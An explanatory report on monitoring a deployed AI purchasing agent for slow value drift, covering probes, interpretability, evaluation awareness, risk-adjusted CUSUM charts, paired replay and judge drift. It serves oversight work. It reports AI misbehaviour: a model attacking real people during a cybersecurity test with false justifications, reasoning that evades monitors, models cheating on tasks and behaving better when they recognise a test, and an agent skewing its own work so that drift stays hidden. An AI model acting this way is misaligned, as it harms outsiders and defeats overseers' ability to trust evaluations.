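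An agent's reasoning and its answers to direct questions can both be unreliable guides to what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

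Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Choosing between two suppliers takes far less thought than that, so the purchasing agent's written reasons may leave out the considerations that decided the order.

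In drift monitoring, if a new model writes less, a count of how often its reasons mention safety will fall even if its choices stay the same.

Value questionnaires ask the agent about itself more systematically. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, designed for humans, describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares scores from such questionnaires with the probabilities that models assign to value-laden responses. It argues that the questionnaires are misleading, partly because a model can recognise what an item measures, such as benevolence, and give the socially desirable answer.

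A constant bias in the agent's answers would matter little for detecting drift, because it cancels out when the company compares two dates. The bigger problem is that the answers may not change when the behaviour does. If the purchasing agent always gives the respectable answer, it will call supplier safety very important whether it puts price first in 20% of conflicts or 27%. The divergence is then close to zero, and using more questionnaires won't reveal the change.

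Concrete scenarios do not always solve this. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on a large set of realistic decisions and found that the values behind their choices were distributed almost identically, with correlations close to 1. Scenarios that barely distinguish ten separate models may not distinguish an agent from a slightly drifted version of itself. The company should therefore choose close calls, where the agent's answers currently vary.

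### Repeating the same questions

A probe is a fixed test situation that the agent faces repeatedly. Outside events such as a steel shortage cannot change the offers in it, which removes one large source of confusion. However, probes provide few observations. Kaplan calculated how small a drift his probes could detect. He measured two tendencies, seeking more resources than a task needs and accepting human oversight, using 30 questions for each tendency and six paraphrases of each question. Because answers to paraphrases of the same question resemble one another, the effective sample size for each tendency was closer to 30 than to 180.

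The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the resource questions, it was about 3 percentage points when the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points when it did so 63% to 85% of the time. Answers vary less when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the test can detect smaller changes there. Halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

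The purchasing agent puts safety first in about 80% of conflicts, so a set of this size would probably miss the 3.6-point rise that six months of slow drift produces. The company should spend any extra money on more questions rather than a better judge, because the language model that scored Kaplan's answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the tested models.

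The company should probe a long-running agent with its current memory loaded, since the drift may lie in its notes rather than in the model. It should run the probes on a temporary copy, so that the working agent doesn't remember the questions or learn from them.

### Tracking an agent through its answers

Kaplan sorted answers into a few categories. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a method for answers that do not fit into categories. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The method treats agents as black boxes, which means that it uses only their inputs and outputs, and it works as follows:

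1. Ask every agent the same questions on several dates, and repeat each question many times.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and average the lists over the repetitions.
3. Calculate the distance between the averages for every pair of agents and dates.
4. Place each agent on each date as a point on a map with a few dimensions, so that the distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible.
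5. Measure how far an agent has moved between two dates. Then shuffle its answers randomly between those dates, many times over, to see how far it would appear to move by chance.

Bridgeford and Helm call the map the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). It includes every agent and date at once, so positions from different years are directly comparable.

One study used 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All used the same small language model, and each drew on one member's Twitter posts up to a given date. Twice a year from 2018 to 2024, the researchers asked each agent 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets, with 25 repetitions of each. They expected the Covid pandemic to change answers about health more than answers on the other two topics.

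The largest movements on health questions clustered around the first two years of the pandemic. The rank correlation between the size of a movement and its closeness to that period was 0.51 (p = 0.014) for health, 0.34 (p = 0.11) for politics and 0.01 for sweets. The questions about sweets were a control, since a general change in style should have affected them too.

The company could copy this design by asking the agent about price and safety, other purchasing matters, and an unrelated topic. If the answers shift equally in all three groups, the agent's style or its model has probably changed. If only the answers about price and safety shift, value drift is a more likely explanation.

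The method is less ready for slow drift. Bridgeford and Helm compared consecutive half-years, so to detect slow drift the company would also have to compare the current position with one from a fixed early date. In simulations, the test for single agents raised false alarms in 5% to 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and a company that runs it every week would notice the extra alarms. Bridgeford and Helm also say that results depend on the choice of questions and that there is no principled way yet to tell whether a set is broad enough. Their test also assumes that answers are independent, which does not suit an agent that carries context between tasks.

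A distance on the map can also show that the purchasing agent has moved, but not in which direction, so someone still has to read the answers to learn whether it moved towards price or safety.

### Measuring inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers look for a direction among them that separates responses that show a trait from responses that do not, and then measure how far the model has moved along it. When Kaplan measured this in the fine-tuned models described earlier, the readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful training grew, even in the model whose answers showed no change while its reasoning was switched on. Activations can therefore reveal drift that is not visible in a model's behaviour.

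A direction that separates two sets of texts may not affect the model's choices. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tests for this by pushing a model's activations along a value direction and looking for changes in its answers to questionnaires and to dilemmas in which two values conflict. A direction for "price over safety" should pass the same test on purchasing decisions before the company trusts it.

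Few companies can use this signal today, because a company that rents its model usually has no access to the activations. An upgrade also replaces the model's internals, so the old direction may be meaningless in the new model, leaving the company without a comparison when it most needs one. Kaplan's evidence comes from two small, openly available models that he changed through training. The purchasing agent's drift may instead come from accumulated notes while the model stays the same, and it is not known whether activations would reveal that kind of drift equally well.

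### Twelve signals in one number

A company that follows several signals may want to combine them. *Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath, proposes an Agent Stability Index with twelve parts in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, settings |
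| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handovers, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index is computed over a rolling window of 50 interactions, and the first 20 interactions form the baseline. Each component of the index is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and components within a group have equal weight. An alarm is raised when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

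All the evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, so the weights and thresholds have not been tested on real agents. The index can also miss the complete collapse of one of its parts. Rath's simulated systems start at about 0.94, and a part in the most heavily weighted group contributes at most 0.10. If one part fell from 1 to 0 and the others held steady, the index would fall to about 0.84 and raise no alarm.

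None of the twelve parts measures how the agent settles a conflict between aims. The purchasing agent could call the same tools in the same order, write answers of the same length and still move from 20% to 27%. The baseline is also too short to detect such a shift reliably, since a rate of 20% estimated from 20 decisions has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

If only one of twelve independent signals with equal noise drifts, averaging them reduces the shift to a twelfth of its original size but reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of twelve. The divergence therefore falls to a twelfth and, by Lorden's rule, detection takes twelve times as long as it would if the drifting signal were monitored alone.

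Keeping twelve separate charts delays detection much less. Together they would raise twelve times as many false alarms as one chart, or about one every two days if each had an average run length of 10,000 decisions. To compensate, the company can raise each chart's average run length to 120,000. The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, which rises from 9.2 to 11.7, so the delay increases by only 27%.

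Averaging works best if all twelve signals drift together, but Kaplan's results suggest that drift can be concentrated. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points while the overall score did not change. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue on more general grounds for profiles with separate dimensions instead of single scores.

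A composite score can still work well for a narrower purpose, such as estimating how far a conversation has strayed from what the user wanted. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* does this with an Intent Drift Score, which combines several features of the conversation and correlates above 0.82 with human ratings. But the score can move in only one direction as the conversation grows, so it cannot show a recovery.

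### When the agent recognises the test

Probes are useful only if the agent treats them as it would treat real work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, and whether it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. Some clues that reveal a test are hard to remove, because many tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to such models.

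The newest models very often recognise that they are being evaluated. In one pre-release test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网 reported in December.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a separate Anthropic audit that looked for such an effect. Readings of the models' internals linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much.

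Other experiments suggest that models behave better when they believe they are in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (Peralice, 2026) measured how often two models cheated on a task with a planted opportunity to do so. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when an extra line at the start of the prompt called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study took a few days and used one artificial task, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

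If a company had upgraded from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and tracked cheating with this task, it would have measured a 46-point fall with the extra line and a 23-point fall without it. Half of the apparent improvement with the line would have come from the new model's response to a label. The bias would largely cancel out between two dates if the model always recognised probes to the same extent and reacted in the same way, but an upgrade can change both. OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased while it trained o3 and newer models for greater capability. Probe results are therefore least reliable when the company compares them from before and after an upgrade.

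The company can make its probes harder to recognise by building them from real past orders, with ordinary suppliers and the usual clutter. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating fresh scenarios, since a model can become familiar with old ones. But fresh scenarios differ in difficulty, which makes results harder to compare over time, so it makes sense to keep some probes fixed and replace others.

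The company should also compare the probes with the agent's real decisions. If the price-first rate stays at 20% in the probes while it climbs to 25% in daily work, the agent may recognise the probes as tests and behave differently in them, or the daily work may have changed.

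## Telling a changed agent from changed work

A steel shortage can raise the purchasing agent's overall price-first rate even though the agent is unchanged. An order is easy if a safe supplier charges little more than the cheapest one, and hard if the gap is large. With the rates in the table below, if the shortage raises hard orders from 20% to 50% of the conflicts, the overall rate rises from 20% to 27.5%, slightly more than it would from a year of slow drift.

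A change in the work can also hide a change in the agent. If the agent becomes more willing to put price first while hard orders become rarer, the two changes can cancel out on the chart. This is more dangerous than a false alarm because nothing on the chart prompts anyone to investigate.

| | Share of hard orders | Price first, easy orders | Price first, hard orders | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
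| At the start | 20% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Changed work, same agent | 50% | 15% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Changed work hides a changed agent | 10% | 17% | 47% | 20% |

### Separate rates for separate kinds of order

The simplest remedy is to chart easy and hard orders separately. If the company also wants a single figure, it can apply the agent's current rates to the original mix of 80% easy and 20% hard orders. The unchanged agent then scores 20% and the changed one 23%, regardless of that month's mix.

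This works well with two classes but badly with forty. If the company also sorts orders by product category and urgency, 400 daily decisions may leave ten in each class. A rate of 20% estimated from ten decisions has a standard error of 13 percentage points. But broad classes can hide changes in the work. If the typical saving on a hard order doubles, the agent may put price first more often within that class without having changed.

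### Predicting each decision

Hospitals that monitor surgeons have the same difficulty, since a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more patients die. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) addressed this by predicting the outcome of each operation separately. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, and used the first two years to estimate how a patient's risk of dying within 30 days depended on a standard score that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The predicted risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

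They then gave each later operation a score. If p is the predicted risk and R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect (2 for a doubling), the score is

W = log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient dies,

W = log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient survives.

Each score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the outcome is if the odds have risen than if they have not. The chart keeps a running total of these scores (a CUSUM) that never falls below zero. With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 to the total if the patient was in the lowest risk group, but only 0.26 if the patient's risk was about 54%.

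For the purchasing agent, p is the predicted probability that an unchanged agent would put price first. The company might want to detect a rise in the odds by a third, which would take the overall rate from 20% to about 25%. The scores are then:

| | Agent puts price first | Agent puts safety first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy order (p = 0.15) | +0.239 | −0.049 |
| Hard order (p = 0.40) | +0.163 | −0.125 |

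An unchanged agent's average score is slightly negative for both kinds of order, so the total won't rise steadily whatever the mix. If the chart used p = 0.20 for every order, the total would rise by nearly 6 points a day during the steel shortage. A chart set for an average run length of 10,000 decisions would then raise an alarm within about a day.

The surgical data contain both errors that adjustment is meant to prevent. Before adjustment, the chart for trainee surgeons signalled unusually good results in early 1995, and the chart for one experienced surgeon signalled unusually bad results in late 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees received the straightforward cases and the experienced surgeon received the difficult ones.

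Adding up the residuals (each outcome, 1 or 0, minus its predicted probability) would be simpler than using likelihood scores. But residuals average zero when nothing has changed, so their total wanders, and the threshold has to be high to avoid false alarms. When both charts were set to average about 9,600 patients before a false alarm, the residual chart took an average of 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds, and the likelihood chart took 215. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommended the likelihood scores over a popular hospital chart of cumulative residuals.

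The method depends on the model's predictions. The company has to fit the model to a period when it was satisfied with the agent and then leave it unchanged, since Steiner and colleagues warn that continually re-estimating a standard can hide small, gradual changes. The model also has to include the features that affect the agent's decisions. If the agent has always made exceptions for urgent orders and the model leaves out urgency, a busy season will look like drift. The model can also predict little about a product line that did not exist when the company fitted it.

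### Giving two versions the same orders

Paired replay compares the current agent with a frozen earlier copy on the same orders, and needs no such model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for military agents. Its "frozen reference twin" keeps the model, settings and starting memory that the testers approved, and periodically processes a sample of the live agent's inputs.

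Pairing also reduces noise, because an order that tempts one version usually tempts the other. If each version's choices have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the difference on one order has variance

Var(difference) = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

This is a special case of a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models on the same questions. Two separate samples of orders have no correlation, so the variance is 2σ². With a correlation of 0.7 it is 0.6σ², less than a third as much. (Miller's worked example has pairing remove a third of the variance at a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.)

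At a price-first rate of 20%, σ² is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.7, the two versions disagree on about one order in ten. Running both on one day's 400 orders then gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for the difference between them, compared with 2.8 for separate samples of 400.

Pairing reduces variance less as the paired answers become less alike. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares the accuracy of image models on original and altered pictures. In its tests, pairing cut the variance to about a third of the unpaired figure when the alteration was a digital corruption, but only to 0.55 and 0.87 of that figure in two other collections.

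Much of the remaining noise comes from the randomness in language models' answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does once the comparison is paired. On a test of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points paired with repeated answers averaged. For two equivalent versions of the purchasing agent, running each order five times on both would cut the standard error from 1.5 to 0.7 points.

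Replaying every order once roughly doubles the model bill. Replaying a tenth of them gives 1,200 pairs a month and a standard error of 0.9 points. That is enough to detect the 3.6 points that slow drift adds in six months, but not the 0.6 points it adds in the first month. If the budget is fixed, the company learns more from replaying additional orders than from replaying the same ones again, because the live agent has already produced half of each new pair.

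The frozen copy also needs a memory. If the company gives it the agent's current notes, any drift in those notes affects both versions, so the comparison can't reveal it. If the copy keeps its old notes, it lacks information about suppliers that have joined since. Testing the copy with each set of notes is worthwhile, because a gap that appears only with the old notes points to the notes as the cause. After each order, the company should erase any notes the copy has added, or the copy will start to drift too.

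A company that rents its model loses the frozen copy when the provider retires that model. It can still give old orders to the current agent and compare its choices with those on record, but this covers only the kinds of order that existed then. The company should collect many answers to each of these orders while the old model is still available, because a single recorded choice shows little about how close the agent came to choosing differently.

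Long tasks are harder to replay than single choices. As Richard and colleagues point out, a replay reproduces only the interactions that the recording captured. If the current agent asks a supplier for a quote that the original agent never requested, the recording has no reply to play back. The company can avoid this by replaying only the final choice between quotes already collected, but then it learns nothing about how the agent collects them.

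### Reweighting the record

When no frozen copy of the agent exists, the record of its past decisions may still be enough. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm about changes it cannot adjust for. The test is a type of conformal martingale, which works like a series of bets, one per decision, that the new data differ from the old. If nothing has changed, the probability that the winnings ever reach c times the starting stake is at most 1/c, so setting the alarm at 100 times the stake limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

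The bets concern how surprising each new decision is compared with those on record. An ordinary test of this kind would soon win its bets during the steel shortage, because hard orders on which the agent put price first make up 8% of the original record but 20% of the new work. Fairly surprising decisions therefore appear more often than they did in the record.

Prinster and colleagues correct for this by weighting each past decision according to its inputs, x:

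w(x) = current frequency of x / original frequency of x.

Hard orders have risen from 20% to 50% of the work, so each one on record gets a weight of 2.5. Easy orders have fallen from 80% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.625. With these weights, hard orders with price first also make up 20% of the record, and the bets stop paying. They would pay again if the agent began to put price first in 47% of hard orders.

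In practice nobody knows the frequencies of every possible order, so the method trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones and derives the weights from its predictions. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and when it rises, the main test starts reweighting. If the main test raises an alarm while the second martingale detects no change in the inputs, Prinster and colleagues infer that responses to the same inputs have changed. If both detect a change, they infer that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct.

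That last inference could mislead the company. If the agent drifts during a steel shortage, both tests may raise an alarm, and a company following the rule would attribute both alarms to the shortage.

The experimental results are encouraging. On data from a survey of medical spending, a harmless change in the mix of people triggered the ordinary test but not the weighted one. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed instead, the weighted test detected the change after about 116 observations, while an earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly took 537 with the same limit on false alarms. However, the monitored systems were small neural networks that made predictions from tables and images, and Prinster and colleagues mention AI agents only as future work.

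The 1/c limit on false alarms may also fail for an agent with memory, even if the agent's values are stable. A correction to the paper added the assumption that new data can depend on which data values came before but not on their order. The latest choices in the purchasing agent's notes may influence its next choice more than older ones do, which would violate this assumption.

### When the agent shapes its own work

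All these adjustments assume that the agent doesn't influence its mix of work. But an agent often chooses some of its work, and adjusting for the mix can then remove the drift the company is looking for.

Suppose the purchasing agent has stopped asking the cheaper safe suppliers for quotes, and there is no steel shortage. The remaining safe offers look expensive, so hard orders rise from 20% to 50% of the total. The agent still puts price first in 15% of easy orders and 40% of hard ones, so the overall rate rises from 20% to 27.5%. Separate rates, risk adjustment and reweighting would all attribute this rise to changed work. Paired replay of the final choices would also miss the change in the agent, because the frozen copy would receive the quotes that the current agent had collected.

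Steiner and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in surgery. They explain that the standard risk score leaves out some relevant factors, such as lung disease, because these depend on the surgeon's own judgement. A surgeon who exaggerated them, knowingly or not, would always appear to do better than predicted.

The company should adjust only for features that the agent cannot influence, such as the part, the quantity, the delivery date and the market price of steel. It should leave out the number of quotes and the gap between them, because the agent's search affects both. The predictions will be less accurate and the chart noisier, but drift in how the agent searches will stay visible. The company can also chart the share of hard orders separately. If human buyers order similar parts, their share of hard orders provides a check, because a real shortage would affect them too.

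Richard and colleagues suggest recording the source and time of everything an agent retrieves, so that evaluators can separate variation in what the agent was given from variation in what it chose to look up. They acknowledge that this does not prove what caused a change.

Over many months, an agent's drift can change even outside conditions. If the agent keeps passing over safe suppliers, some of them will stop bidding, and their absence will look like a change in the market. The company should therefore chart the unadjusted rate next to the adjusted one and investigate whenever the two diverge.

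### When the judge changes

Some signals depend on a language model judge, which might read transcripts to decide whether the agent had a good reason to make an exception. If the provider updates the judge, the scores can change even when the agent and its work stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive judges on fixed sets of answers and found that upgrades are not interchangeable. Moving between adjacent releases of one commercial model did not reliably improve accuracy.

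A newer judge can also be more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three openly available models on the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would have fixed its scores. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each.

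These failures need different responses. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the company can recalibrate them. If the ranking has changed, the company has to re-score the old transcripts with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge doesn't distinguish good cases from bad, the company should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before the switch to find out which of these applies.

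The basic remedy is to keep a fixed set of old transcripts and rescore them with the current judge. Suppose the judge found that 20% of January's exceptions lacked a good reason, and after an update it finds that 26% of June's did. If the updated judge finds 25% in the January transcripts, the agent accounts for only one point of the six-point rise.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turned this into a continuous test. People label a fixed set of items before monitoring begins. The current judge then keeps re-scoring items from this set, and a sequential test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. The agent can't affect these items, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. If this test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set period after the main test's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge.

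Li tried the test on a real switch from one Gemini model to another. With 200 labelled items and one re-scoring for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on ratings of summaries. With 50 labelled items and one re-scoring for every twenty new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

If the re-scoring set is too small, the method can also attribute a change to the wrong source. When Li simulated a harsher judge and used the smaller set, the main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the re-scoring test did. In 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot ratings, the method then attributed the change to the monitored system, although only the judge had changed.

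Even with a large set of human-labeled transcripts, Li's method is designed to attribute the change to the judge when the judge and the agent change together. The company therefore still has to re-score the agent's recent work with a judge it trusts before concluding that the agent hasn't changed. The human labels can also become outdated. If the company tightens its safety rule, the scores from a judge that correctly applies the new rule will differ from labels based on the old one, and the test will show a fault in the judge until people relabel the transcripts.

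## Cumulative-sum tests and slow change

Suppose the company has allowed for changes in the purchasing agent's work and has checked its judge. It now has one noisy number a day, and slow drift may never make any single day stand out. A useful test therefore has to combine weak evidence from many days, which the CUSUM does with a single line of arithmetic.

### Running the test by hand

The company first puts each day's rate on a standard scale by subtracting the baseline of 20% and dividing by the daily standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A day at 22% becomes z = 1, and a day at 19% becomes z = −0.5. It then keeps a running total, starting from zero:

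S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k)

The alarm goes off when S<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the amount by which a day's measurement may exceed the baseline without adding to the total.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, explains why the test needs both the allowance and the reset to zero. A plain sum of the z values tends to move further from zero the longer it runs, even if nothing has changed. After 100 ordinary days, its standard deviation is 10. Subtracting k every day pulls the total down, so only a lasting rise above k can push it up for long. The reset stops the total from going negative. Without it, 100 ordinary days at k = 0.5 would leave a total of about −50, and a later rise of one standard deviation would take 100 days to bring the total back to zero.

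Here are ten invented days with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Day | Price-first rate | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 18.5% | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 23.0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 22.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 24.0% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
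| 10 | 23.5% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 5.25 (alarm) |

No single day is more than two standard deviations above the baseline, but six fairly high days in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. The usual estimate of when the change began is the day after the total was last zero, which is day 5 here. That estimate suits a sudden change, but with slow drift the total keeps falling back to zero during the early weeks, so the last zero may come long after the drift began.

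This chart detects only rises. The company needs a second chart for falls to notice an agent that has become more cautious than the safety rule requires. Each chart gives a false alarm every 940 days, so the two together give one every 470 days. Raising both thresholds from 5 to about 5.7 restores the 940-day interval.

### Where the formula comes from

As on the surgeons' charts, the running total measures how much better a change explains the recent data than no change does. If nothing has changed, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that after a change its mean is δ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of observing z is

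log(f<sub>1</sub>(z) / f<sub>0</sub>(z)) = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

This is the daily step of the CUSUM with k = δ/2, multiplied by δ. The allowance k is therefore half the change the company wants to detect. With k = 0.5, the chart is tuned to a rise of one standard deviation, from 20% to 22%. When the sum reaches the threshold of 5, the results since the last reset are about 150 (e<sup>5</sup>) times as probable under that rise as under no change.

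Nobody knows in advance when the change will start, so the CUSUM uses the starting day that makes the evidence strongest, as Xie and colleagues explain. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero finds this day automatically, because a day that takes the total below zero can only weaken the evidence, and the best starting day must therefore come after it.

The same method works for other distributions. For the raw count of price-first choices among 400 decisions, the formula in Bourazas adds the day's count minus 83.95 to the running total. The normal version subtracts 84 instead, so the approximation makes little difference here.

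### What the proofs cover

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954 as a practical device, without proving it optimal. Lorden showed in 1971 that no test does better in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved, without relying on that limit, that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case mean delay among all tests with at least a given average run length. The worst case combines the least favourable day for the change to start with the least favourable data before that day.

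The theorem assumes independent observations, a known distribution before the change, and a sudden jump to another known distribution. For the purchasing agent, that would mean a rate of exactly 20% until some point and exactly 22% from then on. Slow drift breaks the last assumption because the distribution keeps changing.

*Trivium* (2026), which uses a CUSUM in a system for AI agents with memory, states this limit explicitly. Its guarantee requires the change to add at least a fixed amount of evidence per observation from the moment it starts. Slow drift adds almost none at first, so the guarantee applies only once the drift has grown.

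Even for sudden changes, the ranking depends slightly on how we measure delay. The CUSUM's main rival, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days instead of keeping only the largest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compares the two at an average run length of 1,000. In one case, the CUSUM takes 10.3 observations and Shiryaev–Roberts takes 11.1 if the change comes at the worst time. If the change comes after the procedure has been running for a long time, the CUSUM takes 9.8 and Shiryaev–Roberts takes 9.6, and differences this small would not matter to the company.

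### Three other kinds of chart

The earlier test with a fixed daily limit is a Shewhart chart, which uses only the current day's data. Bourazas points out that it is a special case of the CUSUM, with h = 0 and k equal to the limit. A limit of three standard deviations is therefore ideal for detecting a jump of six, which would take the purchasing agent from 20% to 32% overnight. Companies often run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM to catch large jumps immediately.

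An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent days more weight than older ones:

E<sub>t</sub> = (1 − λ)E<sub>t−1</sub> + λz<sub>t</sub>

With λ = 0.05, each day counts for 5% less than the day after it. The average has a standard deviation of 0.16, so small changes are much easier to see than in daily figures. On a steady slope, however, it lags by about 19 days. A smaller λ reduces the noise further but increases the lag. In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu found the EWMA less efficient than CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts when false alarms are rare. They studied a sudden shift, so their result does not settle which procedure is best for slow drift.

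The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, does not require the company to choose the size of the change. For every possible starting day it finds the size that fits best, and it keeps the strongest result. For a jump m days ago, the evidence is

(sum of the last m values of z)² / 2m.

In the ten-day example, the last six values add up to 8.25, which gives 5.7. The best-fitting rise is 1.4 standard deviations. There is also a version for slopes, which gives later days more weight:

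(Σ j z<sub>j</sub>)² / (2 Σ j²),

where j counts the days since the supposed start of the drift.

The common objection to the GLR is the amount of computation it needs. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, note that the computation for each new observation grows with the length of the record. They propose estimating the size of the change from a short recent window and putting it into the ordinary CUSUM formula. Reducing the computation matters for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but the company gets one number a day. After a year it would have 365 starting days to check, which takes a computer no noticeable time.

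Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*, also keep a running estimate of the change, from the observations since the last reset. They leave out the current observation so that it is not tested against an estimate it helped to produce. They never let the estimated shift in the mean fall below 0.25 standard deviations, which they treat as the smallest meaningful shift. The purchasing agent's drift takes 25 days to reach that size.

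### Slow drift against a fixed baseline

The agent's rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, which is b = 0.01 standard deviations. The baseline stays at 20%. If we ignore the noise, z equals bt after t days of drift.

At first bt is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. This lasts for k/b days. From then on, each day adds a little more than the last, and after s further days the total is about bs²/2. It reaches h when s = √(2h/b). The delay is therefore

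delay ≈ k/b + √(2h/b).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives 50 + 32 = 82 days. The chart registers nothing for the first 50 days, because the drift is still below one percentage point and therefore within the allowance.

A smaller allowance shortens this dead time, but it also weakens the downward pull that prevents false alarms, so the threshold has to rise. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the exchange rate:

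average run length ≈ (e<sup>x</sup> − x − 1) / 2k², where x = 2k(h + 1.166).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average time between false alarms is about 940 days. With k = 0.1, the threshold h has to be 14.5 to give the same interval. The delay in detecting the slope is then 10 + 54 = 64 days, so the smaller allowance k appears to save 18 days.

Most of that saving disappears once we include noise. A chance run of high days can set off either chart early, and this shortens the delay more for the chart with k = 0.5, because the slope alone takes so long to exceed that allowance. With noise, the mean delays are about 58 and 57 days. An allowance of 0.25 does slightly better than either.

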